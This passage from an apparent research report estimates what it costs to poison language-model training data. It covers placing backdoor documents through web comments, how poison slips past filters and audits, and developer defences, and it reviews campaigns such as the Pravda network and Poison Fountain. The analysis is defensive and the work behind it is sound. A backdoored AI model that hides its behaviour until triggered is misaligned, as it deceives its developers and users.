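Whether the attack is worth its cost depends on q and V. The table shows the smallest V that would justify the attack at four hypothetical values of q, assuming 250 documents, one rehearsal and the 0.13% inclusion probability.

| Chance that the behaviour survives to release (q) | At $0.001 per page | At $0.01 per page | At $0.10 per page |
|---|---|---|---|
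| 50% | $92,000 | $96,000 | $130,000 |
| 10% | $460,000 | $480,000 | $650,000 |
| 1% | $4.6 million | $4.8 million | $6.5 million |
| 0.1% | $46 million | $48 million | $65 million |

The answer changes by about 40% across a row and 500-fold down a column. In this example, knowing q would therefore be much more useful than knowing the price of a comment, both to an attacker and to anyone judging how attractive the attack is.

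No published experiment gives a value of q for a frontier model. Results for small models suggest that q might be high for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but close to zero for one that controls an agent if the attacker places only 250 documents. The gibberish backdoor would be worth less to most attackers.

Shifts in a model's opinions are harder to describe with a single probability. Graf and colleagues measured how much of the planted preference remained after fine-tuning rather than how often the attack succeeded. A company that paid to have a model favour its product might be nearly certain of some effect, but the effect could be too small to increase sales. In the formula, a small effect lowers V and leaves q unchanged.

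The attacker can also influence q by choosing n. In the gibberish experiment, the attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250, and the increase would have added only about $1,100 to the cost of placement at one cent per page. Past a certain point, though, adding more poison may have little further effect, as Graf and colleagues found with their largest model.

Rehearsal also raises q, because it lets the attacker discard versions that fail. If it raised the chance of success from 5% to 10%, it would add 5% of V to the expected gain, so it would be worth its $46,000 cost only if V were more than $920,000. An attacker with less at stake would do better to skip it. Poorly funded attackers are therefore likely to make cheap attempts that usually fail. An attacker who expects to gain millions has reason to pay for several rehearsals, though even a successful one shows only that the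 attack works on a small model with the attacker's own version of post-training.

Placement makes up more of the total cost when the behaviour is harder to implant. If controlling an agent takes 50,000 documents, the attacker has to try about 37 million pages. At one cent per page, placement costs about $370,000, and one rehearsal brings the total to about $420,000, or roughly one part in 1,200 of the $500 million. The total now also depends heavily on the assumed price per page, which nobody has tested. It is $83,000 at $0.001 per page and $3.8 million at $0.10. If q is 10%, success has to be worth between $830,000 and $38 million across that range of prices for the attack to break even.

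One attack might poison several developers' models at no extra cost to the attacker, because their training corpora may draw on the same source. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open training corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. If three developers trained on the same documents and the attacker valued success equally at each, the value needed per model would fall to a third of the figure in the table. But developers' filters differ, so a document that gets into one corpus may not get into another.

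The formula also leaves out the risk of punishment and the cost of skilled labour, either of which could exceed all the costs it includes. The risk of punishment has no market price and depends on who the attacker is and where they live. If an engineer spent a year on the attack, at a hypothetical cost of $200,000, the total for 250 documents at one cent per page would rise from about $48,000 to $248,000, and the ratio would fall to about 2,000 to 1.

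## What it costs developers to filter, detect and undo poisoning

The attack costs estimated so far assume that the developer runs only its ordinary quality filters. A developer that spends $1.3 billion on a training run can also afford to check for poisoning, and most checks cost very little compared with the run. Whether they protect the model depends mainly on how much the developer knows about the poison it is looking for and whether it checks before or after pretraining.

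### Reading the whole corpus is cheap

A developer can use a small model, called a classifier, to read every document and score how likely it is to be poisoned. Reading takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. A classifier with 1 billion parameters would need 3 × 10^22 FLOP to read 15 trillion tokens. Assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, as for the attacker's rehearsal, that costs about $67,000, or roughly a twenty-thousandth of the cost of the training run. A model with 70 billion parameters could read the whole corpus for about $4.7 million, less than 0.4% of the cost of the run.

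A real filtering project had costs of the same order. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered a corpus of about 550 billion tokens to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They checked every document against a list of keywords, then ran a classifier on only the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained two or more of the terms. This took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. The same method would cost about $160,000 for 15 trillion tokens.

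The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. That share would be smaller for a frontier model, because training a larger model takes more computing, while classifying the same corpus takes no more than before.

However, O'Brien and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove, so they could draw their keywords from 24,453 documents on the topic and train the classifier on nearly 200,000 labelled examples. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples to train on.

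### Knowing what to look for

Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 100 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 440,000 is poisoned.

The developer can discard them all, since that removes just 1% of the corpus. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document that the keywords flagged, more than 8% of the pretraining data, and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They replaced the missing text by repeating a little of what was left.

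A person would need about five minutes to inspect a 1,500-token document, so inspecting 100 million of them would take about 8.3 million hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost about $170 million. The reviewers would also probably miss most of the poison, because each would read for years between poisoned documents.

A language model with 70 billion parameters could do this second reading of the 100 million documents much more cheaply, for about $47,000, but its judgement may be poor. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models written criteria for spotting errors in text and code from a public poisoning service. The models' agreement with human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Three human annotators scored 0.92 among themselves.

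Ordinary filters help even less. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the data from three published poisoning attacks through public curation pipelines, alongside clean versions of the same documents. The survival rates of poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often. Code from the poisoning service passed a source-code pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered GitHub code. About two thirds of the poisoned code contained an error both before and after filtering, because the pipeline checks whether code is well formed but not whether it works.

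One pipeline for ordinary text removed most of the service's prose, but it removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation, which has a similar format. It kept 13.0% of the poisoned text and only 0.3% of the documentation. A developer might see that most of the poison was gone and wrongly conclude that the filter could recognise it.

Filters designed to find poison have had mixed results. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one that searches collections of captioned images for patterns that poisoned samples share. Over 19 attack configurations, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing method caught 46.9% and wrongly flagged 23.0%. If the new filter worked equally well on text, it would leave about four of the 250 poisoned documents in the corpus and discard some 540 million clean ones. Nobody has shown that it would,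 and an attacker who knew how the filter worked might get more poison past it.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones and tested several detectors of unusual data, as well as a language model that judged each example's quality. Most of these methods found none of the poison. The best scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that is 1 only if a detector finds all the poison and flags nothing else. Each poisoned example looked like an ordinary answer on the right subject, so none could be recognized as poison on its own. Poison made up about 2% of this dataset, nearly 800,000 times the share that 250 documents would make up among 10 billion.

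Some poison may be impossible to filter out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report fine-tuning poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. But its effect depended on its share of the data, and in most tests they poisoned the whole dataset. The result should therefore be more worrying for a developer that trains on a dataset from an untrusted supplier than for one with a few hundred bad pages in a web corpus.

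### Whether an attacker can outnumber a filter

An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, a preprint mainly about defences for image models, argue in an appendix that filtering therefore only raises the attacker's costs by a constant factor. If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents and the attacker needs n to get through, then

documents needed = n ÷ (1 − r)

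An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data must plant 2,500 if a filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Xu and colleagues consider neither number a barrier at web scale, because they treat the cost of an additional document as negligible.

Placing another document has a real cost, even though writing it costs almost nothing. The table applies the multiplier to the earlier estimates for web comments. The last column uses the unfavourable assumptions about registration, moderation and comment length.

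| Share the filter catches | Documents needed | Pages to try at 0.13% | Cost of placement at 1 cent a page | Pages to try with unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 190,000 | $1,900 | 285 million |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1.9 million | $19,000 | 2.85 billion |
| 99% | 25,000 | 19 million | $190,000 | 28.5 billion |

Under the favourable assumptions, Xu and colleagues are right that a well-funded attacker could pay. Under the unfavourable ones, an attacker facing a filter that catches 90% would have to try about nine-tenths as many pages as a Common Crawl archive contains, and a filter that catches 99% would raise that to about nine archives' worth. The same filter could therefore either inconvenience the attacker or stop the attack completely, depending on how hard it is to get a comment published.

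The argument also depends on the filter judging each document independently, so that adding documents improves the attacker's odds without making any of them easier to catch. This is doubtful for a backdoor, because all the documents have to teach the model the same link between a trigger and a behaviour. A developer who notices the link in one document can search the corpus for the rest. Suppose each poisoned document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading the developer to the others. The chance that the developer discovers the whole set is then about 2% with 250 documents, 22% with 2,500 and 92% with 25,000.

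The 1 in 10,000 is hypothetical, and grouping related documents is hard. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates eliminated most of the output of a tool that reused its pages, but very little of the output of tools that generated new text each time. A developer could instead search for rare phrases that appear on many unrelated sites, but a corpus of 10 billion documents also contains a vast number of harmless phrases that fit this description, such as product codes and the names of minor celebrities.

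The attacker's uncertainty also helps the developer. An attacker can't see a private filter, so they don't know whether to plant ten or a hundred times as many documents. If they planned for no filter and exactly 250 of their documents reached one, the attack would fail even if the filter were fairly weak. Catching 60% would leave 100 documents, which had no effect in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The threshold may be lower in other settings, however. When Xu and colleagues tried different amounts of poison on a model with 410 million parameters, a backdoor from 50 documents worked in more than half of their tests.

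### Using the source of a document

A poisoned document may have a suspicious origin even if its text looks normal. Graf and colleagues suggest three ways developers could use a document's origin to defend against poisoning, but they haven't tested any of them. Developers could treat readers' comments separately from a page's main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag newly added user text.

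Removing all comments would block most of the route behind the 0.13% inclusion probability, at least on pages where the developer's software recognises comments. It would affect only 3.4% of pages, but these include discussions in which people explain things to each other, which a developer training a conversational assistant may want.

A cheaper compromise is to examine these pages more closely. If 3.4% of the 10 billion documents contained comments, a model with 70 billion parameters could process all 340 million for about $160,000. The poisoned documents would also be easier to find, because the same 250 would make up a share of these pages about 29 times larger than their share of the whole corpus. The model could also score each comment separately instead of the page as a whole.

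Discarding pages with open comment forms would remove even less data, under 1% of all pages, but it would achieve little. The attacker would need to try about 240,000 pages instead of 190,000, and would have to register on the sites that accept comments. Registering is a real expense for an automated campaign, though nobody has measured it.

Comparing different crawls of the same page is harder to assess. Active sites get new comments constantly, so most flagged pages would be harmless, and the comparison can't help with a page the developer is seeing for the first time. It would be more useful for finding bursts of activity, such as similar comments added to thousands of old pages in the same month.

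Website owners could also make comments harder to abuse by requiring accounts or limiting how often each visitor can post. WordPress, a common blogging platform, runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues detected, so a change to its default settings could affect much of the web. AI developers would benefit without paying anything, but they can't count on these changes because they aren't paying for them.

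A more general defence is to record where every piece of training data came from. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof log of all their training data, then audit the finished model. The note mostly covers employees, state hackers and misaligned AI systems that might slip data into a company's training process to give the model a secret loyalty. A log would expose data with no recorded origin. It does less against a stranger who posts poisoned text on the web, because it would correctly record the page as the source without showing that the writer was malicious.

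Once the developer finds a poisoned page, it could still use the record to trace everything else from the same site and work out when the model was trained on it. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which would cost $1,200 a month to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte. The larger expense is probably the engineering needed to follow text through every stage of filtering, rewriting and mixing, and there is no published figure for that. According to the Forethought note, frontier companies probably only audit their finished models at present.

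Some operators of poisoned pages announce the pages' addresses, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers use these announcements as a warning. This costs almost nothing but misses a lot. The researchers found that 88.5% of the distinct documents from poisoning and crawler-trapping tools they identified in Common Crawl came from two websites that none of the posts they collected had disclosed.

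### Testing the finished model

An audit tests the trained model for bad behaviour, usually without reference to its training data. Draganov and colleagues tried several kinds, including an automated audit in which one language model prompts the suspect model and another grades the conversation. The audits sometimes detected that a model was poisoned, but they performed worse when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits with provenance records and with checks for odd patterns across a whole dataset.

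Xu and colleagues tried a cheaper test on a model whose backdoor worked every time. They had the model generate 100,000 passages from short random openings, then searched these for fragments of the text they had planted. They found none, and varying the settings made no difference. A model can evidently have a backdoor that never shows up in ordinary use, although Xu and colleagues note that they did not test methods that examine a model's internal activity.

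Trying every possible trigger soon becomes too expensive as triggers get longer. For a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that uses 70 billion parameters to write each token, testing every one-token trigger with 50 tokens of output each costs less than a dollar at the prices above. Testing every two-token trigger costs about $40,000, and every three-token trigger about $2 billion, which is more than the training run costs. These estimates are low because chips work less efficiently when a model generates text than when it processes existing text. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy if it is gibberish but difficult if it is a subtle flaw in a program.

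A developer could compare the suspect model with one it knows is clean, but a clean model of the same size costs as much to train, and the developer would have to be sure that the clean model's training data contained no poison. Xu and colleagues suggest that a group of independently trained models might serve instead, but say it is an open question whether this would detect anything.

### Training the backdoor away

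Further training on clean text is another defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Souly and colleagues slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor in experiments with at least 1,700 steps of clean training, about 1.2% of the roughly 142,000 steps in Pythia's original training. The same share of a $1.3 billion run would cost about $16 million, far less than retraining.

The backdoor only weakened, though, and the researchers had added the poison over a short stretch of training. In a frontier model's training data, the 250 poisoned documents would be mixed in with trillions of clean tokens. If the model learned the backdoor despite all that clean text, training it on 1% more might make little difference.

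More aggressive treatment can damage the model. In a small test that they call exploratory, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into a language model with 7 billion parameters, then tried 17 versions of further training on a small set of clean examples to remove it. Nine versions removed the backdoor. The least damaging of those lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 5.4 points. A model that had never been poisoned lost 5.7 points from the same treatment. This suggests that the treatment itself caused the damage, and that using it on a clean model as a precaution would reduce performance by about as much.

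A frontier developer has far more clean data and might avoid much of this loss. When Xu and colleagues applied a related treatment to image models without backdoors, the loss in accuracy fell from 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data to 0.3 points with all of it. They didn't find the same trend in the language model when they used between 250 and 4,000 clean examples. Those sets are tiny by a frontier developer's standards, so it is unclear how much a larger set would help.

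If the developer learns the trigger, it can train the model specifically to remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only 100 to 2,000 examples to suppress theirs, and training on that many would cost a tiny fraction of a new training run. The developer would then have to judge whether the behaviour had gone completely and whether the same attacker had planted another backdoor.

### Finding the poison after pretraining

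To be certain the poison is gone, a developer has to return to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the first poisoned document. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through a training run, the first one appears, on average, about 0.4% (1/251) of the way through. Xu and colleagues conclude that a safe rollback amounts to retraining. On a $1.3 billion run, the developer would keep about $5 million of work and have to repeat the rest.

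Rollback is much cheaper if all the poison came from one source that the developer used late in training. If that source was used only in the last tenth of the run, the developer would have to repeat about $130 million of training. Without a provenance record, the developer may not know which saved copy of the model is clean.

A developer could also accept some risk and roll back only to the 40% mark, when the model would have seen about 100 of the 250 documents. Retraining from there without the other 150 would cost about $780 million. This would work only if 100 documents have no effect, which was true for the models that Souly and colleagues trained but may not be true for a frontier model. If a few thousand targeted examples seemed to solve the problem, few developers would spend $780 million on a repair that might not work.

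As Souly and colleagues point out, the defender still has the advantage of moving second, and it can change how it inspects both the data and the model as it learns more. The low price of scanning adds to this advantage. If someone publishes a better detection method next year, a developer can spend another $67,000 to apply it to text collected years ago, which the attacker can no longer change.

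The advantage shrinks over several generations of models. After a release, the attacker can type the trigger into the public version, see whether the attack worked and adjust the next batch of documents, while a developer that missed the poison learns nothing from the release. Forethought also warns that attackers who can test their poison against a company's filters and audits may learn to get past them, and suggests keeping some details of those defences secret even within the company.

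A developer's ability to act after the attacker is also worth much more before pretraining than after it. Having a 70-billion-parameter model read the entire corpus costs $4.7 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of having to repeat a $1.3 billion run by at least 0.4 percentage points. A developer can easily afford the scan, but no published test shows whether it would find enough of the poison to lower the chance by that much.

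## Poisoning attempts observed so far

Several groups have already tried to influence AI models by putting text on the web, and the largest publishes millions of articles a year. But most of the effects researchers have measured come from chatbots that search the web while answering, and exploiting that search costs an attacker less than poisoning training data.

### Telling training from live search

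A chatbot with web search copies text from some of the search results into the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This doesn't change the model's parameters. An attacker only needs a page that ranks well when a user asks a relevant question, and the developer can end the page's influence by blocking the site. Poison in training data has to be collected by the crawler, pass the filters and survive post-training, but it can stay in the model after the page has disappeared.

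Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about which tech reporters were best at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating its claims. Although the post's title refers to training data, the chatbots very probably didn't learn the claims in training, because developers take far longer than a day to train and release a model. At an assumed $20 an hour, the journalist's time was worth about $7.

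Dates are the simplest way to tell the two routes apart. If a chatbot repeats a claim that first appeared after its model's training data ends, the claim must have come from search or from the user's question. If the claim is older, an investigator can turn search off and ask again. If the chatbot still repeats it, the model may have learned it in training, or it may just be agreeing with a question that assumes the claim is true. Asking about a similar falsehood that nobody has published helps to separate those two explanations.

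A citation is weaker evidence, because a chatbot can find a page that supports something the model had already learned. Researchers can get more direct evidence that a pretrained model trained on a document by giving it the opening and checking whether it continues word for word. A long, exact continuation strongly suggests that the model trained on the text, but not that the text changed its answers to ordinary questions. Showing that requires training two models on data that differs only in the planted text, as Graf and colleagues did with small models. Hardly anyone but the developer could afford to do this for a frontier model.

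### The Pravda network and the audits of chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the network's founder began building it after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the EU sanctioned him in July 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, later counted nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025 (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*).

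Generating the network's 6.3 million articles would cost about $32,000 at $10 per million tokens, if they averaged 500 tokens. The network probably spends less than that on text, because it mostly copies and translates, but staff and hosting would add to the total.

Researchers suspect that the network writes for machines because few people seem to read it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, also notes that the English site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages. The directory is weak evidence on its own, because ordinary news sites provide one to attract search traffic.

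NewsGuard's first audit of the network's influence had the widest impact. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It said the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which refers to search, but Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), changed this to training data.

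A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited Pravda sites, but only four of those did so to support a falsehood.

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% could come from the questions. NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as a user who assumes the claim is true, and as a propagandist who wants help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues object that the audit used obscure prompts, did not publish all of them, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the hostile prompts on the grounds that real users also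 have agendas. That is a fair reason to include them, but the resulting average doesn't measure how often a typical user would see a false claim. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it launched a service to protect AI models from foreign influence alongside the audit.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Fourteen of the 34 citations followed prompts taken from NewsGuard, and the other 20 followed prompts about very specific stories that only Pravda sites had covered. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that successful manipulation would have shown up across all kinds of prompts. This part of their argument is less convincing, because planted text should work best on topics with little reliable text, whether or not the attacker chose them for that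 reason. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out that the network targeted such gaps deliberately, but note that it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk rather than concentrating on obscure subjects.

Later audits also suggest that models get falsehoods mostly from web search rather than training data. In April 2026, Marchl and colleagues asked Claude about ten recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods. It repeated them in 3 of 20 answers to ordinary users' prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. The claims had spread between January and April, so the model is very unlikely to have learned most of them in training. NewsGuard calls this 15% rate a sharp increase from 4% in earlier audits, but with only 20 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 36%.

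The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's audits of false news claims, the share of false answers from ten chatbots rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. Refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period as the chatbots gained live search, so some of the increase may come from chatbots answering questions they used to decline.

Such text also comes from outside the network. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly refuted them. Demos says the method is to place false material on sites that look credible, so that chatbots find it when they search.

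However, search results vary a lot with the questions. The German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, and only two answers named the Pravda network as a source, according to Centrum.cz. NDR also found that the German Pravda site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day. By June 2026 it was publishing about 100 a day.

### Pravda pages in training corpora

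DFRLab found 37 pages from the English Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A developer's filters would remove many of these archived pages. The first and third filters that Graf and colleagues tested would together keep about 14%, or some 5,400 pages, before any removal of duplicates. The second filter selects English text, so it is not counted here.

At 500 tokens each, those 5,400 pages would hold about 2.7 million tokens. This is five times the amount of poison that shifted the opinions of the largest model Graf and colleagues trained, but its share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be about 37 times smaller than the share in their experiment. It is unclear whether 5,400 pages are a lot, because researchers have not settled whether the amount or the share matters. Fine-tuning removed most of the shift in that experiment.

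DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment to argue that this much propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future models. But that experiment trained models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a rare trigger phrase. To change what a model says about the war in Ukraine, propaganda would have to outweigh a great deal of other reporting.

DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the opening sentences of known articles to look for signs that it had been trained on them. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the test could not cover the Pravda network. The model did reproduce almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

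The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site in the Russian influence operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab correctly concludes that archived pages aren't necessarily used in training. But the failed test doesn't prove that Meta left these pages out, because models can learn from text without memorising it.

Some operations have failed for technical reasons. The operators of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, paid to build websites and fill them with articles. DFRLab found no article text in the Common Crawl copies it checked, because articles on many of the sites load only when a browser runs a program on the page.

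Larger counts of Pravda pages may be unreliable. *The Digital Poisoners* searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains and found nearly two million matches for 2024 alone, not counting English text. But the count also includes 879,992 documents for 2020, two years before the network's founder began building it. Two thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established news outlets with "Pravda" in their names, so the domain list probably matched many unrelated articles. The paper classed only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

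He also found 21,998 matching documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a curated training dataset from Nvidia. If the 2.68% applied there too, about 590 would be hardcore propaganda. The high-quality part had 30 matches per million documents, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. The filter may favour well-written propaganda, or it may just favour ordinary newspapers.

At least one developer has acted on the threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports removing every domain under EU sanctions from the training data, including the Pravda network. Blocking a known list costs almost nothing, but it misses copies on other sites. The material could also spread through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. The links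 themselves teach a model very little, but the sentences citing them may repeat the network's claims.

Leaked documents suggest that another Russian operation aims to influence AI models more directly. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) examines 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow company that runs influence campaigns. A plan for Germany recorded 200,000 finished web pages and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The targets measure the agency's own activity, and a contractor has an incentive to report high totals to its client. "Training" might also refer to search, since no outsider can retrain six commercial models a month.

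### State media that nobody wrote for chatbots

The best evidence that outsiders' text has changed commercial models comes from ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies, including a cross-country audit, and concludes that government control of the media already influences models' output through training data. Unlike the chatbot audits, it directly addresses what models learn in training.

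The influence seems to have continued in newer models. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, tested whether models could complete phrases from state-coordinated media when given only the first half. Current models did so at substantially higher rates than the 2023 and 2024 models in the original paper.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web text. State media made up a substantial share of the data in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. Governments have published this material for years, mainly to influence people, so it isn't data poisoning in the sense of text planted to change a model, and its cost isn't comparable to that of a few hundred web pages. An attacker needs fewer pages to reach a given share of the data in a language with little text online, and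 may also face less scrutiny. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that developers may lack enough specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Poison Fountain is an open campaign to damage AI models through their training data. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), it asks website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information, which AI crawlers then collect. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* attributes the campaign to a group of industry insiders. The Register's source, who works for a major US technology company, asked to remain anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check who is behind it.

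The 250-document experiment inspired the project. The Register summarises that experiment as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality, but omits that the poisoned models wrote normally unless a trigger was present. Halder and colleagues found that making a model worse at everything depends on the poisoned share of the corpus.

Poison Fountain would probably need a very large number of pages to have a general effect. To make up 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, it would have to place about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each. If 5.5% of pages survived filtering, crawlers would have to collect about 110 million. Sending them would take roughly 740 gigabytes of data transfer, which costs about $74 at an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte. Writing that many different pages with a language model would cost about $1.8 million at $10 per million tokens, though a program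 that inserts errors into existing text could do it for far less. It would be harder to persuade enough website owners to take part and to get crawlers to follow the links, especially now that developers know about the campaign.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues showed that text from poisoning tools reaches Common Crawl, but its presence there doesn't establish any effect on a finished model. A chatbot could also find one of the pages through live search. A wrong answer citing that page would then be a failure of search, even though the campaign's stated aim is to corrupt training.

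Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists poison images. It makes small changes to a picture so that an image model trained on many such pictures learns to associate a word with the wrong subject. An artist might use it to discourage unlicensed copying. The tool is free, so an artist mainly needs time and computing power to use it.

Nightshade's developers tested it on models they trained or fine-tuned themselves, which shows that it can work when the altered pictures are certain to be in the training data. A commercial developer may not collect the pictures, or may discard or process them before training. The number of artists who use the tool is therefore not a measure of how much it has affected commercial models. A system that only finds an altered picture through live search isn't poisoned, because it hasn't learned from the picture.

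### Commercial attempts

Someone who wants chatbots to recommend a product can use the hot dog method and get results in a day. Planting the same preference through training is slower, because it has to wait for the next model, and less reliable, because fine-tuning can remove much of it.

Companies' own publicity has ended up in training data. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the names of firms from press releases on Glassbridge sites, and the model correctly recalled their phone numbers and web addresses. Advertisers pay for these releases, and crawlers can read the text because it loads without running a program. The test shows that a model can memorise commercial text, but not that its answers will favour the companies' products.

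Other companies pay to change Wikipedia's coverage of them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) found that partners at a London public relations firm had ordered paid edits for clients. Chatbots can pick up such an edit when they search Wikipedia or when their models train on it. An investigator could find out which route mattered by comparing answers with search on and off, using models trained before and after the edit.

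### Has anyone altered a frontier model this way?

Lakera, an AI security company, reports that hidden prompts in code comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code, planted a behaviour in a model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. The account is second-hand and concerns a model that someone had fine-tuned on the contaminated code. That person would have controlled which code went in, as Paxton-Fear did in her $100 demonstration. Confirming that an outsider poisoned the model would require proof that DeepSeek itself had trained on the code, and a test with search turned off.

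None of the other audits, leaks and data searches described here traces a change in a frontier model to text that somebody planted for it to train on. Developers have said little that would settle whether this has happened. InternetUA reports that OpenAI responded to the Demos study by saying that it filters harmful content and works to uncover covert influence campaigns. Anthropic asked about NewsGuard's methods but had not answered NewsGuard's questions about the Claude audit when NewsGuard published. The Google and OpenAI reports that Alyukov and colleagues cite describe attackers using AI for tasks such as phishing and translation, which is a different problem from poisoning training data.

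Few attempts, failed attempts and undetected successes would all leave a similar public record. If each successful attack has a chance d of becoming public, the chance that k successes all stay hidden is

(1 − d)^k

A record with no confirmed cases is good evidence that very few poisoning attempts have succeeded only if successful ones are likely to be detected. If each had a one in two chance of detection, five successes would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 100, even 100 successes would all stay hidden 37% of the time.

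The value of d depends on what the attacker wants. Propaganda has to appear in answers to ordinary questions to influence many people, so auditors have a reasonable chance of finding it. The Pravda network has clearly tried to spread propaganda this way, and audits have mostly found its effects in search. This is modest evidence that its influence through training has been small so far, though many of its pages are too recent to have reached older models. Auditors are much less likely to find a backdoor, and an attacker who wants to use one later has good reason to keep it secret.

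Developers could reduce the uncertainty about propaganda by publishing audits of their models with search turned off and the number of pages from known influence networks that remain after filtering. Publishing results from the harmless test plantings that Zhang and colleagues propose would show how likely an outsider's backdoor attempt is to succeed.

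## Which attackers the costs make plausible

Placing 250 poisoned documents costs about $1,900 at one cent per page, which most people with a steady job could save. The price therefore rules out almost no one with a grievance against an AI company. The other requirements of an attack rule out far more people.

### What each class of attacker can afford

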